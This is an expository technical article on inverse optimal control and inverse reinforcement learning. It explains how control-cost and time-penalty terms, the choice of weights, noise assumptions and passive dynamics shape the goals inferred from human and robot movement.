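# Inverse optimal control with explicit control-cost and time-penalty terms

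## Inferring costs from behaviour, and why control and time get their own terms

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring which cost a person, animal or machine is minimising from how it behaves. Control engineers posed the problem in the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers took it up again around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, and movement scientists now use it to study which costs people minimise when they reach, walk or jump. The answer depends a good deal on which costs the analyst includes, and it is easy to leave out the effort of acting and the passing of time.

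The forward problem, optimal control, is to find the controls (forces, torques or commands) that minimise a given total cost for a system with known dynamics. In *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021) describe how little the goal determines the movement in a task like reaching for a cup. The hand can take many paths to the cup, the arm has more joints than the task needs, and many combinations of tension in opposing muscles produce the same motion. If the total cost includes effort, however, one of the movements that reach the cup has a lower cost than the rest.

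Inverse optimal control (IOC) starts from a recorded reach and looks for a cost under which that reach is optimal or nearly optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning version of the same problem, usually stated with a reward (a negative cost) and somewhat noisy choices. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the two names as synonyms. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) distinguishes them by their starting points, which are the optimal policy (the rule that assigns an action to each situation) for IOC and noisy demonstrations of that policy for IRL. Both differ from imitation learning, which copies the policy without inferring the cost or reward behind it.

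### The parts of the total cost

The versions that concern us here write the total cost as a sum:

total cost = task cost + control cost + time penalty

The task cost expresses what the person wants to achieve. A common choice, described in *Time-Integrated Position Error Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior in Time-Constrained Tasks*, is the squared distance between the hand (or a cursor) and the target at the end of the trial. The control cost penalizes acting and is most often a weighted sum of squared controls, so doubling a force quadruples its contribution. A time penalty is any term that grows with the duration of the behaviour, whatever the path taken. For a movement of duration T, the total time penalty is the cost of time, G(T), and its slope, g(T), is the rate at which the penalty grows as the movement lasts longer. The number that multiplies each term is its weight.

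Some analysts use an energy term, a control cost meant to represent physical work or metabolic energy. This term need not be quadratic in the controls. Ritz and colleagues note that metabolic demand should rise in proportion to muscle force, whereas a quadratic cost fits people's effort better. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment by Morel and colleagues, reviewed in *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* (Cos, 2017). Participants moved the handle of a robot that resisted them and said which of two movements took less effort. Perceived effort rose with the square of the force. So the quadratic form has some empirical support and is not just mathematically convenient, although earlier work on pushing without moving had found a nearly linear relationship.

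In the same experiment, movements that lasted longer felt more effortful, but movements that went further in the same time did not, which makes effort and time seem less separate than the formula suggests. If effort itself accumulates with duration, an analyst who includes both terms should expect them to overlap in the data they explain. The terms also need not be added. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement as an optimal control* multiplies movement time by an accumulated sum of squared velocity and squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), so a delay adds more to the cost of a vigorous movement than to that of a gentle one.

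### What goes wrong without a control cost

A small model shows what each term does. A hand of mass m starts at rest, travels a distance x in T seconds and comes to rest again, and the cup stands at distance d. The cheapest way to do this is to push forwards at first and backwards later, and the squared force then adds up over the movement to 12m²x²/T³. With weights q on missing the cup, r on squared force and g on each second, the total cost is

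J = q(d − x)² + 12rm²x²/T³ + gT

Suppose first that the experimenter dictates T. The best stopping point is then

x = d · q / (q + 12rm²/T³)

which falls short of the cup whenever r is above zero. The last few centimetres bring only a small gain in accuracy, and they cost more than that in force. For a one-kilogram hand, a duration of 0.6 seconds and a cup 30 cm away, a ratio q/r of 500 (in metres, newtons and seconds) puts the hand at 27 cm.

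If an analyst models the same reach without a control cost (r = 0), the best movement ends exactly at the cup, however small q is. The analyst must then explain the missing 3 cm by the person's goal, concluding either that they were aiming for 27 cm or that they did not care much about reaching 30 cm. However much data the analyst collects, this model cannot represent the possibility that the person wanted to reach the cup but found the movement effortful.

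People seem to avoid this mistake without training. *The naïve utility calculus*, by Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, proposes that both children and adults explain other people's actions by weighing the rewards those people expect against the costs they expect.

Including a control cost allows for the second reading but doesn't establish that it is correct. Somebody who barely wants the cup and finds moving easy stops at 27 cm, and so does somebody who wants it badly and finds moving hard, as long as the ratio q/r is the same. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the single reach, such as an independent measure of effort. Comparisons within one person are easier because r is the same when the same arm reaches for two cups under the same conditions, so the two ratios show which cup matters more.

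### Only ratios of weights can be learned

Doubling q, r and g together doubles J for every possible movement, so the same movement still minimises J. The behaviour of a perfect optimiser therefore cannot reveal the overall size of the weights, and analysts set it by convention. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, fix the weight on control (as an identity matrix when there are several controls) and infer the others. *Goal completion* requires the absolute sizes of the weights to sum to 1. Such a convention also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions, would "explain" any behaviour because it makes every behaviour optimal.

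Setting r to 1 is harmless as long as the other weights stay free. Fixing a second weight is an assumption, because the ratio it sets may not fit the data, so it is good to check whether the conclusions depend on the chosen value. *Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* does this. Its effort term is squared joint torque plus a small quadratic control cost, which gives the movement a realistic velocity profile. The study fixes the weight of the control cost at 0.005, and values from 0.0001 to 0.1 did not change its conclusions about the cost of time.

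Alternatively, the analyst can list candidate costs in advance and learn their weights jointly from the data. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for human reaching with seven candidates, and fits separate weights to each stretch of the movement. Li and colleagues describe two ways of computing the weights. A bilevel method tries a set of weights, solves the whole optimal control problem, compares the result with the recording and then tries new weights, which is slow. An optimality-residual method avoids the repeated solving by picking the weights under which the recorded movement comes closest to meeting the mathematical conditions that any optimal movement must satisfy.

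Joint learning removes one kind of arbitrariness but adds another, because with more cost terms, more combinations of weights may fit the same movement. A cost or weight is identifiable if the data, given the model, determine it uniquely.

### Fixed and free durations

When the experimenter sets the duration, gT in the formula above is the same for every movement the person could have made. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and any value of g fits equally well. For example, reaches made in time with a metronome give no information about how heavily a person penalises each second. The same problem arises when an analysis takes the recorded duration as given and compares only paths of that duration.

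Let the person choose T, and a second condition appears: the effort saved by taking an instant longer must equal the price of that instant. In the model this gives

g = 36rm²x²/T⁴

and the two observations, where the hand stopped and when, are now enough to find both ratios. A self-chosen reach that ends at 27 cm after 0.6 seconds implies, with r set to 1, a q of 500 and a g of about 20. These numbers also show why nobody should read weights as importance. At the optimum the task term, with its weight of 500, makes up about 3% of the total cost. Effort makes up 24% and time 73%. Measure the miss in centimetres instead of metres and the 500 becomes 0.05.

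When the duration T is free, the model also needs the time penalty to give a finite optimal duration. Without it, effort shrinks towards zero as T grows, so a longer reach is always better. According to *Stochastic optimal feedforward-feedback control determines timing and variability of arm movements*, earlier arm models used a cost of time to limit duration for this reason, with parameters that IOC can infer from observed timing. The paper also argues that movement noise can account for the timing of simple pointing without this term.

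Metabolic energy alone can also set a finite duration, since (as Cos notes) the energy used in a free reach first falls and then rises as the reach gets slower. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* tested this by adding mass at the hand. Reaching then used more energy, and people slowed down by about as much as minimising energy predicts. But they were consistently slower than the energy minimum, and adding a cost of inaccuracy explained their durations better. This is a problem for inverse optimal control because the inferred cost of time absorbs errors in the other terms. An analyst who considered only energy and time would have to explain the slowness with a negative cost of time, as if people preferred to take longer, when they were moving slowly to be accurate.

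### Noisy behaviour and the maximum-entropy model

People's reaches vary, so a model in which they always move optimally rules out nearly all real reaches. The usual remedy is a maximum-entropy model, which describes a noisy agent whose behaviour becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, so that the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(−J). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a close relative of this model the most popular formulation of IRL. Doubling all the weights leaves the best movement unchanged but narrows the scatter around it, so the overall size of the weights measures how consistent the person is. The model can also be used to quantify the mistake described earlier. Suppose the reaches with a dictated duration of 0.6 seconds end at 27 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A learner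 with both terms recovers a q of 4,500 and an r of 9, which is the ratio of 500 again. A learner without a control cost has to treat every reach as a failed attempt at 30 cm, and its best fit is a q of 500. This understates how much the person cares about the cup by a factor of nine, and collecting more reaches of the same kind will not correct the error.

### From autopilots to arms

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked for all the quadratic costs that make a given linear feedback rule optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already worked out some simple cases. Engineers soon applied the question to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, started from published mathematical models of human operators who worked a control to keep a displayed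 error near zero. They dropped the reaction delay from the models and computed the cost that each operator would be minimising. They had fewer equations than unknowns, so they set the weight on control to 1 and assumed that no products of different variables entered the cost. Several of the remaining weights came out negative, which would mean that the operators preferred larger errors.

Obermayer and Muckler did not conclude that the operators were irrational, because the data were thin and the published models might have missed signals that the operators responded to. When they added one such signal to one of the models, the negative weight disappeared. They also pointed out that someone who minimises absolute error rather than squared error may look non-optimal under a method that allows only squared terms. This is misspecification, a difference between the model the analyst assumes and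 the process that produced the behaviour, and it occurred in what must be one of the first applications to people.

The machine-learning line starts with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000. The same difficulty arose there, because a large set of rewards fits any one behaviour and the learner needs an extra rule to choose among them. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is the same idea as candidate costs. Their example was driving, a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. Ziebart and colleagues added the maximum-entropy model in 2008.

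Meanwhile, from the 1980s on, movement scientists had been proposing one cost at a time that people might minimise, such as jerk, muscle force or the noise that comes with large motor commands, and checking each against recorded movements. Inverse methods let them fit a mixture of costs instead. Mombaur and colleagues did this for walking in 2010, and *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* did it for arm movements in 2011. By 2020, Westermann, Lin and Kulić were fitting standing broad jumps in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, using weights that may change between take-off and landing.

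## Linear systems with quadratic costs: what a feedback rule reveals

For linear systems with quadratic costs, an analyst can write down every cost that makes a given behaviour optimal, and so separate what the behaviour shows about a person's goal from what the analyst assumed. For more complex movements, such as a jump or a walk, the analyst can compute weights that fit but can rarely say which other weights would fit equally well.

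A linear system changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where the state x lists the quantities of interest (the position and velocity of a cart, for instance), u lists the controls, and A and B are known matrices. The total cost is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The first part is the task cost, which penalizes states away from zero, and the second is the control cost. Q and R are symmetric matrices. Their diagonal entries weight squares, such as position squared, and their other entries weight products, such as position times velocity. Analysts normally require that no state has a negative cost and that every nonzero control has a positive one. There is no time penalty because the behaviour either continues indefinitely or ends at a set time.

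Engineers call the forward problem the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). When the behaviour goes on indefinitely, the best controls follow a fixed feedback rule, u = −Kx, so the person pushes back in proportion to the error. With enough recordings of x and u, an analyst can estimate the gain matrix K by regression and then ask, as Kalman did in 1964, whether any pair Q and R makes this gain optimal and, if so, which pairs do.

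### One state and one control

With a single state and a single control the system is dx/dt = ax + bu, the rule is u = −kx, and the cost has just two weights, q and r. The lowest cost that the person can achieve from state x is px² for some number p. Optimality requires k = bp/r and 2ap − b²p²/r + q = 0, which is a small case of what control theorists call the Riccati equation. Eliminating p gives

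q/r = k² − 2ak/b

Let a = b = 1. Without control, the system moves away from zero, like a broomstick balanced on an open palm. A person who steadies it with a gain of 3 behaves as if q/r were 9 − 6 = 3.

Any gain above 1 brings this system back to zero, but a gain of 1.5 is not optimal for any non-negative q. It gives q/r = −0.75, which would mean the person preferred larger errors. It also corrects errors slowly. From a starting error of 1, it accumulates 1 unit of squared error and 2.25 of squared control, whereas a gain of 2 accumulates 0.5 and 2. A gain of 2 is therefore better for anyone who wants to reduce error, effort or both. In general, if b is positive, a stabilising gain k is optimal for some non-negative q exactly when k ≥ 2a/b (for a > 0) or k ≥ 0 (for a ≤ 0).

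Kalman found the equivalent test for any number of states and one control. It uses the return difference, which is defined by cutting the feedback loop at one point and sending in a sinusoidal signal. The return difference is the signal sent in minus the signal that comes back, relative to the signal sent in. Kalman proved that a stabilising rule is optimal if and only if the return difference has a size of at least one at every frequency. In the one-state system its squared size at frequency ω is 1 + (q/r)b²/(ω² + a²), so it is below one exactly when q is negative. Control engineers already used the return difference to measure how well feedback protects a system against changes in its components. With the broomstick, a gain of 3 halves the effect of a slow change, and a gain of 1.5 doubles it. For several controls this test is not sufficient, and Fujii and Narazaki (1984) completed it with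 a second, geometric condition.

### An overshoot and an invisible weight

Now suppose the person pushes a frictionless cart of mass 1 towards a mark with force u = −k₁x − k₂v, where x is position and v is velocity. With r set to 1, the same algebra gives weights of k₁² on position squared and k₂² − 2k₁ on velocity squared. For example, gains of k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 3 give weights of 16 and 1.

If the second gain is lowered to 2, the velocity weight becomes −4, and the cart, starting from rest, overshoots the mark by 16% of its starting distance. Under a rule of this kind, the largest overshoot consistent with minimising a non-negative quadratic cost on position, velocity and force is about 4%. Real people may well overshoot more because they react late or see the cart imprecisely, and the model leaves both out. So a negative weight, like those Obermayer and Muckler computed for their operators,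 is better evidence that the model is misspecified than that the operator likes speed.

These formulas omit the weight on position times velocity because the best gains do not depend on it. The integral of 2xv over the movement is the final position squared minus the initial position squared, whatever path the cart took, so it is the same for every movement from the same start to the mark. Setting this weight to zero, as Obermayer and Muckler did with all products, therefore does no harm. The weight still has no effect on the best gains if the cart gets heavier, because velocity is the rate of change of position in every mechanical task.

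### Counting what stays open

With more states, the number p becomes a symmetric matrix P, and the optimality conditions become

BᵀP = RK
AᵀP + PA + Q = KᵀRK

A cart that two motors drive across a tabletop has four states (two positions and two velocities) and two controls, so its gain has 2 × 4 = 8 entries. Q contains 10 independent numbers and R contains 3. One of these 13 only sets the overall scale, which leaves 12. No method can recover 12 independent numbers from 8, so at least 4 remain undetermined even with perfect data.

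*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) gives two general limits on how many unknowns a linear feedback rule can determine. With n states and m controls, the number cannot exceed mn, and it cannot exceed the number of control values in the recording. If the cost also has linear terms, as it does when the target is not zero, the rule gains a constant offset and the first limit rises to m(n + 1), which is 10 here. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so several costs can still fit when both are met.

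For the tabletop cart, three of the four open numbers are weights in Q on products of position and velocity: east–west position with east–west velocity, the same pair for north–south, and a mixed combination of the two directions. The total of each product over a movement depends only on where the cart starts and ends. In general, (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 numbers in Q remain open once R is known, and Li and colleagues derived an explicit expression for all the equivalent costs.

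The fourth open number is in R and is more troublesome than the others. Apart from scale, R has two free entries, the weight on the second control relative to the first and the weight on their product. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that the symmetry of P restricts R, since it forces the matrix RKB to be symmetric too. With two controls, this gives one equation for R's two free entries.

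The entries of KB give how strongly each control reacts to what every control, including itself, has just done. Suppose two hands share a task, and the analyst assumes that the cost has no term in the product of their pushes. If the left hand corrects for the right hand's pushes three times as strongly as the right corrects for the left's, the right hand's control-cost weight must be three times the left's. If neither hand reacts to the other, the equation becomes 0 = 0, and the ratio of the two weights could be anything.

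### What it means to set R to the identity

Most studies, according to Cao and colleagues, avoid the problem by setting R to the identity matrix. The usual reason is that Q and R share an arbitrary scale, but fixing that scale takes only one number. Jin and colleagues, for instance, only require the diagonal entries of R to sum to 1. The two conventions are the same for a single control, but with two controls, choosing the identity matrix also assumes that both controls have equal weight and that their product has no weight.

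Whether the first assumption makes sense depends on the units. If one control is a force in newtons and the other a torque in newton-metres, the identity matrix penalizes one newton as much as one newton-metre. Measuring the torque in newton-centimetres instead makes the penalty on the same torque 10,000 times larger.

In return, the problem becomes much easier, because P is the only unknown left in the condition BᵀP = RK. Most of the uniqueness proofs described below start from this simpler problem. The analyst can sometimes also tell from the data that the choice of R was bad. For example, if KB is not symmetric, no Q makes the gain optimal when R is the identity. An analyst who never questions R might then conclude that the person was not optimising anything.

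An analyst is most easily misled when the model fits all the data. Suppose a person uses each hand to keep a separate pointer at zero, and each hand directly sets its pointer's speed. Each pointer is an integrator with a = 0 and b = 1, so the formula for one state reduces to q = rk². The person uses a gain of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The analyst sets R to the identity, gets state weights of 1 and 4, and reports that the person cares four times as much about the right-hand pointer.

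But if the right hand is weak and its control cost is four times the left hand's, the weights are 1 and 16. The person then cares sixteen times as much about the right-hand pointer, and the analyst has understated the difference by a factor of four. If the right hand's control cost is instead a quarter of the left hand's, the weights are 1 and 1, and the person cares equally about both pointers. The recorded movements are identical in all three cases and the fit is perfect each time, so longer recordings do not help tell the cases apart.

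The reach for a cup was ambiguous in the same way, but comparing reaches for two cups avoided the problem because the same arm made both, so the control weight cancelled. Here we are comparing two hands, and the weight no longer cancels.

### When the behaviour has a set end

In a task with a deadline the best gain changes as the end approaches, and this gives the analyst more to work with. Suppose the one-state cost also includes a terminal term, fx², for the state at the end. The formula for the running weight then has one more part:

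q/r = k² − 2ak/b − (dk/dt)/b

The gain at the final time is bf/r, so the full curve of the gain over time determines the ratios for error along the way and at the end.

An analyst who treats a rule with a deadline as a permanent one will drop the formula's last term, which accounts for the gain's rate of change, and can infer a completely different goal. For example, a person might move a pointer with a = 0 and b = 1, and care a great deal about where it ends up but not at all about where it is before then. Half a second before the end, the best gain is close to 2 and is rising by about 4 per second, so the full formula gives q/r ≈ 4 − 4 = 0, which is correct because the person doesn't care about the earlier position. Without the last term, the formula gives about 4, which describes someone who minds being off target throughout the movement.

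A deadline also makes some hidden weights detectable. The cart may now stop short of the mark, so a weight on position times velocity changes the cost unless a change in the terminal weight offsets it. If the analyst knows R and the terminal weights, and the controls can steer the system to any state, the gain over time determines Q uniquely. Li and colleagues, who set R to the identity, give a necessary and sufficient condition for some quadratic cost to fit a behaviour of this kind. For behaviour that no such cost fits, they use convex optimisation to find an approximate answer.

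Similar results exist for systems that move in discrete steps. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, give sufficient conditions for a unique cost when the observations are exact. They also prove that their estimate is statistically consistent when the observations contain random errors that average to zero, meaning that it approaches the true cost as the data grow. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) also allows negative state weights, which can make sense over a limited time because the person can gain only a limited amount from them. Under its assumptions, two different state costs never produce the same behaviour at every step, but one assumption is that R is the identity, so the theorem would not have helped with the two pointers.

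Cao and colleagues instead assume that the analyst knows the state and terminal weights and wants to find R. The matrix P then follows from a linear equation that does not contain R, and the condition BᵀP = RK gives R. R is unique exactly when the rows of the gain are linearly independent over the whole period, meaning that no control is a fixed combination of the others throughout. It is enough for the gain to have full rank at one instant. This method could suit an experiment that pays people for accuracy by a published formula, although the analyst would have to believe that participants care only about the payments.

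Often the analyst does not know the target either. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) treats Q, R and the target as unknown. Q and R can still be recovered only up to a common scale factor, and the data do not determine the target in any direction that Q does not penalize. For example, if someone does not care how high their hand ends up, we cannot infer a target height from the movement. For a system with four states, the paper's sufficient conditions also require at least five repetitions that differ enough from one another at every time step.

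### Computing the weights from an imperfect gain

An estimated gain contains errors, so it will rarely satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. Once K is known, however, both matrix conditions are linear in P, Q and R. Together with the requirements on the signs of the costs, they form a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard software either finds a solution or shows that there is none. This is a simple form of an optimality-residual method.

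Priess and colleagues used this approach in *Solutions to the Inverse LQR Problem With Application to Biological Systems Analysis* (2015), with both Q and R unknown. When errors in the estimated gain leave the program without a solution, they instead search for the weights whose optimal gain is closest to the estimate. They applied the method to people keeping their posture while sitting on a moving robot. Menner and Zeilinger (2018) also worked on convex versions in *Convex Formulations and Algebraic Solutions for Linear Quadratic Inverse Optimal Control Problems*. Convexity helps because the solver cannot get stuck on a fit that is only locally best.

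Convexity does not make the cost unique, however. When many pairs of Q and R produce the same gain, the program returns one of them, and which one depends on the extra criterion the analyst has added, such as making the weights as equal as possible. That is fine as a rule for choosing, but a reader who sees the weights for someone's balance could easily mistake a property of the criterion for a property of the person.

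### Predicting without knowing the cost

How much this matters depends on how the analyst will use the cost. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) argues that a good estimate of the gain is enough to predict behaviour, even when the estimated Q behind it is wrong, and that this is the best anyone can do when Q is not identifiable.

Jin and colleagues make this precise for an agent that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. All costs that reproduce the observed actions predict the same action at any state in the affine hull of the observed states, which is the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains them all. Two observed states give a line, and five in general position are enough to cover a four-dimensional system. After that, exact observations from further states add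 no information about the cost. Outside the hull, Jin and colleagues can only bound the prediction error. If Q and R are known and only the linear terms are missing, a single exact observation provides everything that can be learned about the cost, and the predictions are right at every state.

These guarantees hold for the same system and the same planning horizon. In numerical tests with noisy observations, costs inferred at one horizon also predicted actions well at others. But predictions can fail when the system changes, as the two-pointer example shows. Suppose the experimenter connects both hands to a single pointer, whose speed is the sum of the two hands' inputs. An analyst who set R to the identity would predict that each hand will do half the work. If the right hand's true control cost is four times the left's, the left hand will do 80% of the work.

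That trial would also reveal the ratio of the two hands' control-cost weights, which could not be determined with separate pointers, if the analyst assumes that the product of the two hands' pushes has no weight of its own. Without this assumption, R cannot be determined even here, because Cao and colleagues' uniqueness result fails when two controls have the same effect on the system.

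## Models in which noise sets the price of control

When behaviour doesn't determine the control cost, one option is to set R to the identity matrix. A group of models from the 2000s instead ties the control cost to the system's randomness. In these models, the control cost depends on how much the agent changes what the system would have done without control, and a given push has a lower cost when the system is more random. An analyst who knows how the system behaves without control can then calculate the task cost directly from the agent's behaviour. Often nobody knows this, and a wrong guess changes the inferred goal.

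### Paying to depart from the passive dynamics

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, solved the inverse problem for a type of model that Todorov and Kappen had developed a few years earlier. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual machine-learning model of a series of choices with partly random outcomes. The passive dynamics are the probabilities p(x′|x) that the system moves from state x to state x′ if the agent does nothing. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives two examples: the physics of a cart and pole when nobody applies a force, and a random walk for an agent on a grid.

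The agent can replace p with any other probabilities π, as long as it uses only transitions that p allows. Each step then costs

q(x) + Σ π(x′|x) ln[π(x′|x) / p(x′|x)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Here q(x) is the task cost of being in state x. The second part is the control cost, a quantity known as relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the agent leaves the system alone, and it grows as π moves away from p. Without it, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out, the agent would simply jump to the cheapest state.

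Let v(x) be the lowest total cost that the agent can expect from state x onwards. The best probabilities are then proportional to p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′)), so the agent makes cheap states more likely than they would otherwise be, but doesn't rule out expensive ones. The values satisfy

v(x) = q(x) − ln Σ p(x′|x) exp(−v(x′))

which is a linear equation in exp(−v), hence "linearly solvable". This version is for tasks that end when the agent reaches a final state. Combining it with the best probabilities gives a formula that holds for every possible transition:

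ln[π(x′|x) / p(x′|x)] = v(x) − q(x) − v(x′)

Now compare two transitions from the same state x, one to A and one to B. They share v(x) and q(x), so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

v(B) − v(A) = ln[π(A|x) / p(A|x)] − ln[π(B|x) / p(B|x)]

The analyst therefore gets value differences from the ratios of observed to passive probabilities. Once enough of these differences link the states, the previous formula gives q(x).

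### A fork with two outcomes

Suppose a person at a fork ends up at A in 80% of trials and at B in 20%. The analyst assumes that each outcome would occur half the time without control. The ratios of observed to assumed frequency are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B, so B is worse than A by ln(1.6/0.4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

If the ground slopes towards A, so that the passive probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is only 0.54. With a steeper slope and passive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is −0.81, which means the person prefers B and is working against the slope, although they still end up at A four times out of five. All three answers fit the observed 80% and 20% exactly.

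A mistake about the passive dynamics also affects the inferred state cost of the fork. Suppose that one step earlier the person could go to the fork or straight to A, with passive probabilities that really are equal, and chose the fork in 30% of trials. The fork's value is then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 above A's. An analyst who assumes equal passive probabilities at the fork subtracts ln 1.6 = 0.47 and gets a state cost of 0.38. If those probabilities are really 0.7 and 0.3, the analyst should have subtracted only 0.13, for a state cost of 0.71. Ignoring the slope therefore makes the inferred state cost about half of what it should be.

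Dvijotham and Todorov emphasise that the policy determines the costs and values uniquely here, unlike in most IRL, though it does so only for a given p. If the analyst also learned p from the same data without restrictions, setting p equal to the observed probabilities would fit perfectly, with equal values everywhere and no state costs, and the person would appear to have no preferences. Learning p therefore requires additional assumptions, and Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that future work might take this approach.

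The model also fixes the weight on relative entropy at 1. *Hierarchy through Composition* makes this weight a parameter, which trades off the value of states against the control cost and determines how random the agent is. A difference of 2.77 with a weight of 2 produces the same behaviour as a difference of 1.39 with a weight of 1. The reach for a cup has the same ambiguity between goal and effort.

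In a task with an end, adding a constant to the cost of every non-final state imposes a time penalty, because the agent incurs it at each step until it finishes. The formula can recover this penalty along with the rest of q. If the task never ends, the constant doesn't change behaviour, so the analyst can't detect it.

### How well the inversion works

With real data the analyst has counts of transitions rather than exact probabilities. Dvijotham and Todorov choose the values v that make the counts most likely, which is a convex problem, and then calculate q from v. Unlike a bilevel method, this doesn't require solving the forward problem repeatedly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that a learned value function may need dynamics similar to the original ones, while a reward function can be used under different dynamics. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour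 in a changed system should therefore calculate q rather than stop at v.

Dvijotham and Todorov first tested the method on a grid with obstacles, where the demonstrator was an ordinary MDP agent whose cost did not include relative entropy. They gave every method the true visit frequencies, which is equivalent to unlimited data. The policy their method inferred had a cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. These results are encouraging because the demonstrator did not belong to the model's class, but other tasks may not give such good results.

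In a second test, the demonstrator had to bring an inverted pendulum close to upright with little velocity. The new method's policy was almost identical to the optimal policy and had an average cost of 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for one by Syed and colleagues. This time the demonstrator matched the method's assumptions exactly, and the method was given the correct passive dynamics. Neither test examined the effect of incorrect passive dynamics, such as a wrong value for a slope or a pendulum's weight.

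The same paper shows that Ziebart and colleagues' original maximum-entropy method solves a special case of this problem, in which every possible next state is equally likely without control. An analyst who uses that method therefore assumes a control cost even without specifying one. For a pendulum, assuming equally likely next states would amount to ignoring gravity, and the analyst might wrongly attribute its fall to the controller's preference for having it hang down.

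### Why the control weight is one over the noise

For continuous movements, the relative entropy turns into the familiar quadratic control cost. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ enters a system through the same channel as the control u. Over a short time h, the noise scatters the outcome with variance hσ², and the control shifts its centre by hu. The relative entropy between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

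(hu)² / (2hσ²) = h · u² / (2σ²)

The control cost per unit of time is u²/(2σ²), where u is the size of the push and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Halving σ therefore quadruples the control cost of the same push. A push that is small compared with the usual scatter hardly changes what the system would have done without it, but the same push changes it a lot when there is little noise.

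Dvijotham and Todorov call this link between noise and cost unusual, but note that rescaling q can compensate for it. This works for a single control weight, but with several controls the model also fixes the ratios between their weights, which rescaling q cannot change. In path-integral models, which compute optimal behaviour by averaging over random paths, the general rule is λR⁻¹ = Σ, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix and λ is a constant. The noise must also act only where the controls can. For example, a sideways gust would not fit a model of a cart whose controls only push it forwards and backwards.

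In the two-pointer example, this rule would determine how much more the person cared about the right-hand pointer, which the movements alone couldn't show. If the noise in the right hand has half the standard deviation of the noise in the left, the rule makes the right hand's control weight four times the left's, so the person cares sixteen times as much about the right-hand pointer.

Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, argue that noisy controls should have a low control cost because the agent needs a lot of authority over them. This makes sense when designing a controller, but it is doubtful as a claim about people. Fatigue, for instance, could plausibly make an arm both shakier and more effortful to move, a combination the model rules out. Tying control cost to noise removes the ambiguity in R,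 but unless someone measures effort separately, it is as much an assumption as the identity matrix was.

### What the spread of actions can reveal

In maximum-entropy models with a quadratic cost, the analyst instead leaves the control weight free and treats the variation in a person's actions as part of their choice. Levine and Koltun note that an expert in this kind of model acts more predictably when a poor choice would be much worse than a good one, and more randomly when the options are about equally good. The spread of the actions can therefore determine the overall size of the weights.

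Take a pointer that moves by u at each step, so that x′ = x + u, and a cost of qx² + ru² per step. The model predicts that u will follow a normal distribution with mean −kx and some variance s². Working through the optimality conditions gives

r = (1 − k) / (2s²) and q = k² / (2s²)

The ratio q/r depends only on the gain k, and s² sets the size of both weights. A person who corrects half the error at each step (k = 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, has r = 1 and q = 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1 cm instead, both weights are a quarter as large.

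Suppose the extra spread comes from a tremor that the person can't control. The analyst attributes it all to choice and concludes that this person cares a quarter as much about the target as the first person does, even though the two may have identical goals and effort costs. The ratio of 0.5 is still correct, so the model predicts the average correction well, but comparing the size of q between the two people would be a mistake.

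The inference gets worse if the analyst fixes the control weight r in advance. Suppose they set r to 1, the correct value for both people. The model can then account for the tremor only by making the target less important. With a long recording of the second person, the best-fitting q is about 0.035 instead of 0.5, and the fitted model corrects only 17% of the error at each step, compared with 50% in the recording. Extra noise can therefore distort the inferred goal even when r is correct. Leaving r free would have prevented this error in the ratio. The analyst could at least detect the problem by comparing the fitted gain with the recorded one.

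### From simulated points to robot arms

From about 2010, robotics researchers used these models to learn cost functions from demonstrations. They mostly wanted a robot that could do the task, so they had less reason than movement scientists to care whether the control weight was right.

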